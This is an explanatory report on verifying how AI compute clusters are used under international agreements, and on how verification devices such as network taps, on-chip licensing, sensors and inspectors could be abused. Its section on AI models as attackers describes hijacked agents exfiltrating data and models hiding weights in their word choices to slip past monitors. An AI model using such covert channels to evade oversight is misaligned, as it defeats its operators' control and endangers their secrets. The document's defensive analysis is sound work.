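# Verifiability and security in AI compute clusters

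## What it takes to verify an AI cluster, and what its security protects

An AI compute cluster is a large group of specialized chips, usually thousands in one data center, that work together as a single machine. Developers use clusters for training, which produces a model from data, and for inference, which uses the finished model to answer requests. Verification is a check by an outside party that a cluster's owner uses it as claimed. A regulator might want verification to enforce a domestic rule on AI, and a state might want it before accepting limits that a rival could secretly ignore.

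Suppose two rival states have agreed to declare every training run above a certain size. One owns a data center with 20,000 AI chips and claims they only serve a chatbot. The other asks for proof that no undeclared training happens there. A satellite image would show the building and its cooling plant, and perhaps allow a guess at its power supply, but it couldn't show which job the chips are doing, because the same chips in the same racks can do either. To find out, the second state needs inspectors in the building, measuring equipment on the cables, or records from the chips themselves.

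Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined this kind of case, assuming that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat. Most of the methods they surveyed needed years of further research, and they argued that more access, such as physical inspections, could often substitute for the missing technology. But more access also creates security risks for the owner. An inspector who can examine the servers may also be able to steal from them, and anyone who breaks into a device that reads a cable for the verifier can read the cable too.

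The prover is the party that owns or operates the cluster and has to show what it does there. The verifier is an outside party, such as a regulator, an auditor or another state, that checks the prover's claims. Both may have secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a verifier's test for knowledge about biological weapons. The test may itself contain such knowledge, and a prover that sees the questions beforehand can prepare its model to pass.

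### From chip to building

The smallest unit considered here is the accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic for AI models and is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Fast memory in the same package holds the model while the chip works on it. Several accelerators share a server with an ordinary processor, the CPU, which runs the operating system. Operators mount servers in racks and group the racks into pods that share network switches. The building supplies power and cooling. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that at this density hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. Technicians therefore regularly have reason to open servers and swap parts.

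The accelerators exchange data over the backend network, which may use links such as Nvidia's NVLink inside a rack and a network such as InfiniBand between racks. During training, each accelerator handles a share of the work, and all of them must constantly exchange gradients, the corrections used to update the model. The frontend network connects the servers to storage and, through a gateway, to users. It carries prompts and training data in and answers out.

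Each server's motherboard has a small computer called the management controller, which administrators reach over a separate management network. They use it to restart the server, change how it boots or install new firmware (the low-level software inside its components) without help from the operating system. The controller also records temperature, power draw and fan speed, which could help a verifier estimate how hard the chips are working. An attacker who takes over the controller can bypass many of the server's other defenses.

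### What the owner protects

Most discussions start with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. RAND (2024), the US research institute whose report on securing weights shaped much of the later work, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would pay only to run the model, which RAND estimated cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

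The size of model weights gives them some protection. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, nobody can memorize terabytes, so an attacker who gets in must still move the weights out through the main network, the management network or a covert channel. Copying out a two-terabyte file would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about six months at 1 megabit per second. Any new connection that a verifier asks for therefore has to be assessed for how fast it could carry the weights out.

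Algorithms are much less bulky than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, identified 44 ways an attacker might obtain the methods and design know-how behind better models, and observed that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal an insight. An inspector walking through a control room is probably a greater danger to the algorithms than to the weights. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalization, so that few people and few places hold a complete insight. A verifier who has to understand a whole training run would weaken that protection.

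The cluster also holds customers' secrets, in their prompts, documents and personal records. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust problem among customers, model owners and the data center operator, none of whom can fully rely on the others. A verifier would add a fourth party. The cluster's owner wants it to keep running, too. One failed server can halt a weeks-long training run, so equipment in the path of the traffic can do harm by breaking down, even if it never leaks anything.

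### Security levels and attacker classes

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a system can probably withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some measures that the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and attacks with no chosen target | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
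| SL2 | OC2: professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Guards at data centers, encryption of weights in transit |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Interfaces that hinder copying of weights, sweeps for unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state groups, which can mount over 100 a year | Hardware limits on output rate, computation on protected data |
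| SL5 | OC5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give priority | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

Insiders, people who misuse legitimate access, first appear on this scale at SL3. Inspectors and technicians who service the verifier's equipment are potential insiders, and if a rival state employs them, that state is an OC4 or OC5 attacker. A facility that admits foreign inspectors would therefore need defenses from the lower half of the table, regardless of what it needed before. The theme of SL3 is a smaller attack surface, meaning fewer points where an attacker can try to enter, extract data or disrupt the system. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", and verification equipment enlarges that surface.

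The security levels are based on expert judgment, and the experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels also cover only the theft of model weights, so a cluster could reach a high level and still be vulnerable to sabotage or the theft of its algorithms.

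In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach for the time being. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, government specialists and data center firms, wants it to be an option by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for the task force, drafts requirements for defending against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. The draft puts systems that handle weights into enclaves within a network that has no outside connection, and physically limits the enclaves' outgoing bandwidth. Only staff with the highest clearance may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two of them must always be present. Everyone else, including vendors, needs a continuous escort. A device that reports to another government would probably need special provision under these rules.

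Most facilities fall far short of this. Guo and Tomlinson, writing in July 2026, still found no established standards, guidelines or best practices specifically for AI data center security. Their draft, open for comment until September 25, covers the computing environment and leaves the building, staff and suppliers to separate work. A NIST workshop agenda (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a standard for SL3 and a framework for AI data centers, so several efforts are under way. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), notes that outside classified settings, existing standards rarely require enough control over emanations, the electromagnetic and other signals that leak from working equipment. This gap matters for verification because some of the sensors a verifier might install would measure such signals.

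### What a verifier may want to check

One claim to verify is that the chips are in the declared building and have stayed there. Inspectors can check this by counting the chips and setting up cameras. Scher and Thiergart also discuss checking a chip's approximate location by having it answer signals from servers at known places, since the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be.

Compute accounting is meant to verify the amount of computing. The prover keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier tests whether it is correct, and the prover then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The 20,000 chips in the example have 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm that declared work used 14 million of them, the case against a violation depends on what someone could train with the other 400,000, and on how many of those the prover lost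 to repairs and idle time.

It is harder to establish whether chips are training a model or serving one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that readings such as power consumption would be enough against a determined state, and see more promise in limiting bandwidth. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and an external link that is fast enough for text but much too slow to exchange gradients with other groups during training. The verifier may also want to confirm that customers are getting the same model that passed a safety test.

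Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the whole task in two. The verifier has to confirm that declared uses of computing follow the rules, and also that no undeclared uses exist, either in known data centers or in hidden ones. They confine themselves to uses that occupy thousands of chips for several months, and propose six largely independent layers of verification:

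1. Security features on the AI chips could make the chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis.
2. Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work.
3. Analog sensors would measure quantities such as power use, while secure computers check that the declared work is genuine and adds up to the measured total.
4. Whistleblower programs would give staff a safe way to report violations, and a reason to do so.
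5. Interviews with personnel might expose violations through inconsistencies in what people say.
6. National intelligence agencies would collect evidence by their own means, possibly without the prover's cooperation.

Baker and colleagues believe that any one of these, if fully developed, could eventually verify compliance by itself. They expect that a prover could circumvent the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblowing and interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state whose accomplices are loyal and lie well.

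### The technical vocabulary

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. As the chip starts up, it measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key protected by the hardware. Anyone who extracts the key can forge the statement. A verifier abroad might receive a statement from one GPU in the example data center that it is a genuine part with approved firmware, and check the signature against the manufacturer's records.

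A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, meant to keep code and data secret from the machine's owner. A testing institute could load its confidential questions into one, a developer could load its model's weights, and only the score would come out. Harack reports a similar demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the parties inspected the code together and then ran it on data that each kept private. He thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against a serious effort by the United States or China.

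A hash commitment is a short digital fingerprint that fixes data without revealing it. Suppose the prover hands over a fingerprint of its training log for March 3. In June the verifier picks that day for inspection, and the prover presents the log in a secure room. If anyone has changed even one digit since the handover, the log won't match the fingerprint. But a log that was false from the start would still match, so Harack wants the prover's hardware to generate the commitments in a way the verifier has reason to trust.

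The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, and it is often larger than it looks. For example, the owner of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU may claim that nobody can read the GPU's memory from the rest of the server. Thiergart and colleagues point out that this isolation depends on a trusted execution environment in the server's CPU, so the CPU is also part of the trusted computing base and a flaw in it can defeat the claim. They add that commercial chipmakers do not promise resistance to physical attack, which is a serious omission when the prover has the chips in its own building and may want to cheat.

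### Three questions

Verification could open new routes into a cluster for thieves, saboteurs and spies. Baker and colleagues found it unclear how to combine verification mechanisms so that they cover each other's weak points without creating new ones.

The prover and verifier should weigh those routes against the value of the proof. Some exposure of algorithms might be acceptable if the check restrains a rival, but not if the rival can evade it.

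Retrofitting chips or facilities with verification equipment may weaken their protection. Baker and colleagues expect that some versions of taps and sensors could be added to existing hardware, even insecure chips. But IAPS argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include when a data center is designed, and that some must be included then.

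## Threat analysis: how each verification mechanism could be attacked

The harm an attacker could do through a verification mechanism depends on where the mechanism connects to the cluster and what it can do there. One prover might accept a power meter on each rack, while another might accept a circuit in each chip that stops the chip unless the verifier keeps renewing a license. An attacker who took over the meters would get a record of power use, but one who took over the licensing could shut down the data center.

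The attacker may be an outside hacker, the verifier using its access to spy, or a verifier employee doing so against orders. A technician who works for the prover could misuse the new equipment, and a supplier could tamper with it before delivery. The prover as an organization will want to forge the evidence if it is breaking the agreement, but it has little reason to steal from or sabotage itself.

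Baker and colleagues point out that many of these technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested. The last two columns of the table are therefore inferences from the access each mechanism needs, and few entries are supported by records of real attacks.

| Mechanism | Interface it adds | Privilege it holds | Who could abuse it | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip attestation and logging | Firmware and signing keys in the AI chip | Reads code and data during processing | Supplier, outside hacker, prover | Theft of weights, forged logs |
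| On-chip licensing | A lock that needs regular renewal | Slows or stops the chip | Verifier, verifier's insider, supplier, outside hacker | Shutdown, use under forged licenses |
| Network tap that copies traffic | A device on a cable, with storage | Reads traffic | Verifier and its insiders, prover's insider, supplier | Theft of weights, prompts or code |
| Network gateway in the traffic's path | A device that all traffic must cross | Reads, rewrites, delays and drops traffic | The same people, and outside hackers | Theft, corrupted traffic, outage |
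| Analog sensor | A meter or probe near chips, servers or racks | Measures power, heat or emissions | Verifier, supplier, prover | Leaked workload details, perhaps keys; false readings |
| Inspector | A visitor in the building | Sees, hears and may touch equipment | Verifier, verifier's insider, prover | Stolen know-how, planted devices, staged visits |
| Interview | A private talk with staff | Learns what the employee will tell | Verifier, verifier's insider, prover | Leaked secrets, recruited spies, false testimony |
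| Remote reporting link | A lasting connection to the outside | Sends data out, may let commands in | Outside hacker, verifier, verifier's insider | Theft, sabotage of many devices at once, false reports |

### On-chip features

On-chip features have the deepest access because they observe code and data inside the chip that processes them. In one scheme from Baker and colleagues, system software on the prover's chips would issue workload certificates, which are signed statements of which code and data produced a given model. The software must inspect the workload to issue an accurate certificate, so anyone who subverted it could probably also read the weights.

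The supplier is in the best position to compromise a chip's firmware, because chip designers usually hold the authority to sign updates. Baker and colleagues list abuse of this authority among the problems to solve. If a Chinese data center used American chips under a US–China agreement, the designer could in principle sign an update that copied data or issued false certificates.

Hidden functions in the silicon are harder still to rule out. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) notes that inspectors cannot check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, except perhaps by methods that destroy it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Nobody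 can patch a malicious circuit after delivery, so the owner would have to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 GPUs would cost $120 billion.

A cheating prover could build a cluster in which some chips follow the logging rules and others exchange data off the record. It could also alter the readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the performance counters that already track a chip's operations as the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging. Dedicated security features are better suited to the purpose, but their record is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite several cases in which individual researchers on low budgets bypassed the security features of leading companies.

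### Network taps

Baker and colleagues estimate that about a terabyte per second would pass through a tap right next to the accelerators, and about 100 gigabytes per second through one between servers or racks. Even at the lower rate, two terabytes would pass in 20 seconds, as much data as the weights of a large model. The tap would keep only random samples for later analysis, because the full traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds. These samples may contain pieces of weights, training data or code, so an attacker could also steal data from wherever they are stored.

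Taps also conflict with encryption. According to Baker and colleagues, a tap is useful only if the chips exchange data unencrypted or the prover shares the decryption key. They suggest keeping the shared key only on computers that the prover supervises, which limits the exposure but still creates a second copy of the key.

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose would sit between the data center and the outside world. In one position they consider, it would be just inside the point where the facility decrypts incoming traffic, so it would handle customers' prompts and the model's answers in plain text. The verifier would receive only hashes, so a rival government couldn't read the prompts remotely, but a technician with access to the gateway or the company that built it might be able to.

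A dishonest prover would try to send its data out without passing through the gateway. The gateway proves something only if it is the only path out of the building, and Cankaya and colleagues list radio emissions, power lines and even heat as possible alternatives. They compare the problem to an insider threat, because the verifier is trying to prevent secret communication between the prover and the prover's own machines.

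### Analog sensors

A few ordinary electricity meters can measure the power use of a whole data center, and a spy who read them would learn little that the electricity company doesn't already know. Baker and colleagues think that measuring individual chips precisely may require the prover to alter its servers and fit a component between each chip and its power supply. But this would add thousands of parts, each of which could break or carry a hidden function, and a fault in one could stop its chip.

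Precise power readings can also reveal secrets. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that an attacker who accurately measures a processor's power use while it runs protected code can infer information about the protected data. The equipment a verifier needs to recognize a workload might therefore be similar to what a spy needs to steal a cryptographic key, although the spy would probably need much finer readings. The prover should insist on hardware that cannot exceed the agreed sampling rate.

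Forgery is the more likely abuse. A prover could run hidden cables or an unmetered generator to undeclared chips. It might also pad its declared code with unnecessary operations, so that the declared work appears to need more computing than it does. Baker and colleagues suggest that someone might be able to condense a workload into fewer chip-hours while preserving its power pattern, but they don't know how practical this would be.

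A developer or state could also mislead the verifier by splitting a large workload into small ones that look innocent. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verifier could identify large training runs by their size in an agreement between states, because the state is in effect the only customer and can split the work this way. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an openly released language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In principle, its developers could have declared that training as 58 runs of 10²² operations each. Software that classifies workloads has reached 95% accuracy at recognizing AI training, but in settings where nobody was trying to fool it.

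### Inspectors and interviews

Inspectors see and hear whatever is around them, and without precautions they could plant a device or carry something out. Baker and colleagues propose that the prover's representatives accompany inspectors throughout, a practice taken from nuclear arms control. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that future inspectors have less to see. This advice is much cheaper to follow before a site is built.

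The prover's insiders may also benefit from a visit, because if an employee steals data on the day foreign inspectors are in the building, suspicion will fall on the inspectors first. Good records of who went where would protect both sides.

Interviews need no equipment and give the verifier access to whatever the employee knows. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Having so many contributors makes a conspiracy harder to keep secret, but it also gives a foreign intelligence service more people to approach. In the program that Baker and colleagues outline, employees would regularly visit a building secured by the verifier, near the prover's offices. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that the prover could not work out who had reported a violation. But this privacy would also help an intelligence officer trying to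 recruit an engineer.

Baker and colleagues propose agreeing on the permitted questions beforehand, which would let employees tell the prover if the verifier pressed them for trade secrets. However, an employee who had accepted a bribe would keep quiet. The prover could also cheat by sending impostors, or by confining the violation to a few loyal people and letting everyone else answer honestly. Rewards for whistleblowers may attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when the verifier can confirm a report independently. Harack and colleagues conclude that personnel-based checks are less suitable as the main support of an agreement because they have security problems and may be unreliable.

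### Remote reporting links

If taps, sensors and chips all reported to the verifier over a permanent connection, an attacker would no longer have to enter the building. According to Baker and colleagues, keeping the devices disconnected from the internet benefits the prover in two ways. It makes it harder for a device to send data to the verifier. It also makes it harder for the verifier to send one message to many devices at once, an ability that could make sabotage much easier.

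A slow link would protect the weights but not small secrets. At one kilobit per second, leaking a 256-bit cryptographic key would take about a quarter of a second, and leaking a short description of a new training method would not take much longer. The prover therefore needs to control the content of the reports as well as their size.

The verifier's end of the link also needs protection. An agency that received reports from many data centers would hold activity records for all of them, and a hacker who broke into the agency could learn about every one of those data centers without having to attack the data centers themselves.

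Inspectors could instead read the devices' logs on site, under supervision, as Baker and colleagues suggest. The verifier would then learn of a violation later, and some checks wouldn't work at all. For example, Baker and colleagues note that querying chips at random moments to confirm that approved firmware is still running may be incompatible with disconnecting them from outside networks. Location checks that depend on a chip's response time also need a live connection.

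### Mechanisms that read and mechanisms that block

A passive mechanism only reads data, while an active one can change, delay, block or disable something. Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by purpose into monitoring, verification and enforcement, but mechanisms outside the enforcement category can also be active. The gateway of Cankaya and colleagues is meant to collect evidence, and to do so it must hold back every packet and rewrite parts of it. Baker and colleagues mention a check in which a tap fills a cluster's memory with known data and then requests it back, to confirm that the memory holds nothing else. Such a tap can write to the cluster, so the prover should assess it as an active device even if it only reads most of the time.

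Active mechanisms threaten availability, the cluster's ability to work when its owner needs it. If a power sensor fails, the verifier loses some readings, but the chips keep running and the two sides can dispute the gap afterwards. The effect of a failed remote off switch depends on what the chip does when no message arrives. Ansari describes an offline licensing scheme, developed in an earlier RAND study, in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its license expires. In a design by Petrie, thousands of small circuits across the chip each need their authorization renewed and interrupt essential functions if it expires.

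Suppose the 20,000 chips in the example data center need a new license every week. An attacker could stop them by preventing the licensing authority from issuing new licenses before the current ones expire, without forging anything or entering the data center. A fire, a lost signing key or a software error at the authority would have the same effect. All the chips would stop together, so neither spare servers nor the prover's own technicians would help.

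The verifier could also disable chips deliberately. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, since many states would refuse to give another state such leverage. A rival could withhold licenses in a crisis that had nothing to do with AI. Some designs permanently destroy the chip's internal connections if they detect tampering, so a saboteur would only need to trigger the detector to disable the chip.

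If governments share control over the chips, security depends on whether the chips keep running or shut down by default. If every government must approve each renewal, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing. If every government must approve a shutdown, a single hostile state can't shut down the prover's chips, but a violator needs only one ally to escape enforcement. A majority rule falls between the two. Baker and colleagues describe a version of offline licensing that gives no government a veto. A known set of the prover's own chips would grant the licenses, and the verifier would monitor all communication with them. A saboteur could still attack these chips, so Baker and colleagues recommend keeping verified spares in highly secure storage. This version seems preferable wherever the purpose is to find undeclared computing, because the verifier gets the information without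 control over the cluster.

### Three tiers of attacker

The RAND classes described earlier rank attackers who want to steal weights, while Ansari ranks attackers who want to defeat a control built into hardware and who may possess that hardware.

To avoid licensing costs or reporting duties, commercial actors would mostly exploit weak firmware protection or restructure their workloads. Ansari thinks current techniques such as signed firmware can in principle deal with these actors.

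Well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions could also attack some chips physically. Commercially available tools can extract secrets from small security circuits by measuring their power use or emissions, or corrupt a license check by disturbing the voltage. Petrie's design allows each circuit about 40,000 transistors, and Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for defenses against such attacks.

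Nation-states have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits or reverse-engineer it completely, but Ansari considers doing this to thousands of chips economically implausible. The more serious danger is a backdoor that a state inserts during design, manufacture or packaging, since it would reach a whole production run.

No known design would keep all of these attackers out, and Ansari argues that none has to. Against commercial and non-state actors, the protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance. Against states, it should ensure that an attack leaves evidence inspectors can find later. Ansari compares this to the seals and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

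The argument is convincing for forged evidence. A violation that matters would probably require many altered chips. If a prover had opened 1,000 of its 20,000 chips, inspectors who examined 100 at random would have a better than 99% chance of picking at least one opened chip. They would still have to recognize the damage, and do so early enough to leave time for a response before the violation achieves its purpose.

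Tamper evidence protects much less well against theft and shutdown than against false reports. A broken seal might show the owner that someone copied its weights last month, but the copy still exists. A backdoor added at the factory doesn't break any seal. Ansari hopes that cross-sections of sampled chips or inconsistencies in a chip registry would expose the tampering, though inspectors may struggle to find a small malicious change in a design they don't fully know. Tamper evidence may therefore satisfy a verifier who fears false reports but leave the prover exposed to the losses it fears most.

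### AI models as attackers

An AI model running in the cluster is already inside the cluster's defenses. If it works as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, it may also have permission to read files, write code or manage jobs. It then resembles an insider, whether it is pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend or an outsider has taken control of it.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tested whether an outsider could hijack agents on scientific computing clusters and use them to extract data. In a controlled environment, four kinds of attack all succeeded. They extracted only 1,158 bytes in total, but that is enough to hold 36 cryptographic keys of 256 bits. The experiment didn't test whether a model could break into verification hardware on its own initiative.

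An attacker could smuggle model weights out of a cluster by hiding data in the choices a model makes among plausible words as it writes. Cankaya and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still escape after a verifier recomputes the answers to check them. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the attacker controls every answer from a fully used cluster. At the same rate per token, one server with eight GPUs would need more than 150 years. The estimate was made with a dishonest prover in mind, but a model that produces the answers could in principle use the same channel.

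Baker and colleagues expect interviews and whistleblower programs to become less effective if AI systems take over engineering work, because fewer people would know about a violation. They mention training those systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but the people who run the project could remove that training.

Baker and colleagues consider AI auditors, which the verifier could supply to examine the prover's data and design new tests as they go. Unlike a human inspector, an AI auditor can have its memory erased afterwards. But the prover would still be letting a rival's software read its secrets, and the auditor could hide information in its findings. A yes or no on compliance leaves very little room for hidden information, while detailed findings leave more.

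### Verifiability as a security property

Most of the analysis so far treats verification as a security risk. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) argues that data center security should include the ability to prove how the data center works. Aarne proposes extending attestation from single devices to the whole facility and combining it with verifiable access controls and tamper-evident cameras that outside parties could consult. An AI company could then show continuously that it meets its security requirements, which would give customers more reason to trust it. Aarne thinks the same system might later support international agreements, but that it first needs more research and precise standards.

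Another reason to think verifiability helps security is that the evidence it produces can also help the owner. Attestation that shows an auditor that the firmware is approved can also alert the owner when someone has replaced it, and a reliable record of who entered a server room can help someone investigate a theft. *Attestation is All You Need* offers some support, since its attestation-based system detected all four attacks on the agents. However, the test was small, the system's own designers chose the attacks, and there was no outside verifier who might misuse the results.

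The argument works well when the owner and the verifier need the same tools and want the same outcome. A domestic regulator and an AI company both want to know whether a technician has altered a server, and neither wants a foreign state to steal the weights. Baker and colleagues expect that a secure operating system built for verification would also help protect model weights more generally. The company may then recover much of the cost of verification through better security.

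A verifier that is also a rival could use the information it collects to attack the cluster. Its hackers could use a list of the exact firmware on every server to choose which known flaws to try. Cameras in the building show where the guards stand and when they change shifts, and a live report of a failed security check reveals when the defenses are down. Baker and colleagues point out that better AI security could make it harder to verify compliance through cyber espionage, so a rival that relies on such espionage has a reason to leave some weaknesses in place.

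A third-party verifier would reduce this conflict. Baker and colleagues think provers would trust a third party more easily, although it might take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major state. The facility could also reveal less. Aarne wants disclosure to preserve privacy, for instance by proving a model's general architecture without revealing its weights. If the verifier is a rival, the prover would have to protect details of its defenses in the same way. The verifier could learn that all servers run approved firmware without seeing the version numbers, camera images or alarms.

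## Theory: weighing what verification proves against what it exposes

A verifier that learns only that all servers run approved firmware has little to exploit. But if it suspects the answer is false, it has to ask for more, such as version numbers, logs or a visit to the server room, each of which would also reveal something about the prover's defenses. Political scientists who study arms control have a theory of this tradeoff, and cryptographers have a theory of opponents who cheat only when they expect not to be caught. Both theories help decide how much verification a cluster should have, although most of the numbers needed for an exact answer don't exist yet.

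### The transparency-security tradeoff

Governments spend heavily on weapons even where agreed limits would leave both sides better off. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this mainly to the problem of monitoring. They argue that monitoring must detect cheating often enough to deter it (the transparency requirement) without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal (the security requirement).

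In their model, a verifier monitors a prover that could arm in secret. In each period the prover can invest in arming at a cost *k*, and the investment succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the verifier detects the attempt with probability *τ*. Detection ends the deal, and so does success, because the new weapons become common knowledge. *S* is the value that the deal creates by sparing both sides the costs of arming and conflict. *G* is what successful arming would gain the prover, compared with its position after punishment. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the deal can deter secret arming if

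[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the most the prover can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain minus the cost. In an invented example, an attempt has a 10% chance of success and a cost of 1, and the deal is worth 10. The verifier then has to detect at least 44% of failed attempts if successful arming would gain the prover 60, and at least 67% if it would gain 80.

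Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only whether the prover was complying, the two states could always find a deal, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. The prover does better with the deal than without it, so it would open up as far as necessary. But openness usually also helps the verifier in a conflict. The deal then has to give the verifier at least what it could get by acting on what it has learned, and give the prover at least what it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. Above some level of openness, the deal isn't valuable enough to do both. If that level gives only a 50% chance of detecting cheating, and deterring it requires 67%, no deal is possible.

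The tradeoff is worse when the forbidden activity is small, quick, spread over many sites or similar to permitted work, because inspectors then need more access to be equally confident. The tradeoff also depends on which other secrets are, in Coe and Vaynman's word, "colocated" with the activity. Inspectors in the example data center, where 20,000 chips serve a chatbot, might learn some trade secrets. If an intelligence agency rented a tenth of those chips, the same inspection could also expose the agency's work, without making the verifier any more confident.

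Coe and Vaynman treat the budget for monitoring as negligible. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes the resources that monitoring takes but not the security risk from what it exposes. In Gan's model, two rival powers pause AI development while their stock of chips keeps growing. Each month, a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier faster, so the other side would have less time to respond and more monitoring would be needed. In an illustrative calculation, an agreement that both would join remains possible for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Including the security risk would presumably shorten these periods, so a level of exposure that is acceptable when a pause begins may not provide enough assurance two years later.

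### How the tradeoff applies to AI

Many technologies have both civilian and military uses, and some are much easier to monitor than others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on two properties from a 2023 study of such technologies by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one. When it is low, the verifier needs more access. Integration is how many other military and civilian activities depend on the technology. When it is high, an inspector who examines one activity will learn about others. Fixed missile silos are large and easy to recognize from a distance. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

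AI models seem to do badly on both counts, since the same model may answer customers' questions and help plan a military operation. Daley places large computing clusters somewhere between the silo and the fermenter. They are fairly easy to find because they need a lot of power and cooling and depend on a concentrated chip supply chain. This is a reason to verify computing hardware rather than models. Shared use remains a problem, however, because the same buildings and chips may serve a commercial product, intelligence analysts and a military program.

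Harack and colleagues expect workable tradeoffs for most of the AI agreements they examine. They say a tradeoff's severity depends on how sensitive the exposed information is, how much a check reveals beyond compliance, and what the verifier's intelligence agencies could find out anyway. A check would involve no tradeoff if it revealed only compliance, or if it told the verifier only what those agencies already knew.

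They give the location of chips as an example. An agreement is easier to verify if inspectors can go to every data center and find each chip where the prover declared it. But a military that depends on those chips won't want a rival to know where they all are, and even in peacetime the locations could help someone plan a cyberattack. Harack and colleagues suggest special hardware that would monitor the chips strictly while making them impossible to locate accurately. The verifier would then have to trust this hardware instead of visiting the data centers and counting the chips itself.

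Much of the pressure for access comes from the need to prove a negative. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but can't as easily prove that it lacks one or that no secret team is working on one.

Daley is less hopeful that a verifier can be limited to learning only about compliance. A series of innocent-looking attestations may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is. The verifier can also store the data and analyze it years later with better AI. A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but daily answers add up to more than a thousand per rack in three years.

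Daley expects this to set off a feedback loop. A prover that fears such inferences will restrict the data, which leaves the verifier less certain. Opponents of the agreement can then cite the uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the prover more fearful. As a remedy, he proposes "filterability", meaning that the prover can check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. He admits that it is still conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state.

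### Covert adversaries

Few mechanisms would qualify if verification had to stop every possible attack. Cryptography offers a weaker standard. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2009) studies parties who want to compute a joint result without showing each other their private data. Earlier work had mostly assumed either that the parties followed the rules and only tried to learn from the messages they received, or that they might do anything at all. Protection against parties who might do anything was possible but inefficient. Aumann and Lindell introduced the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat in any way but wants to avoid getting caught. They thought this described many companies, politicians and diplomats, for whom the embarrassment of being caught would be too damaging.

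They measure protection by the deterrence factor, *ε*. If a strategy gives the cheater a chance *p* of success, the honest side will detect the cheating with probability at least *ε* × *p*. Cheating can still succeed, but it always carries a risk of detection. In one of their protocols, a party sends several scrambled copies of the computation and the other party opens all but one to check them. With three copies, and each bit of input split into three shares, the deterrence factor is one half. With ten of each, it is about 0.9. A verifier that checks a random sample of the prover's records relies on the same principle.

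For a party that weighs its expected gains and losses, cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × penalty > gain

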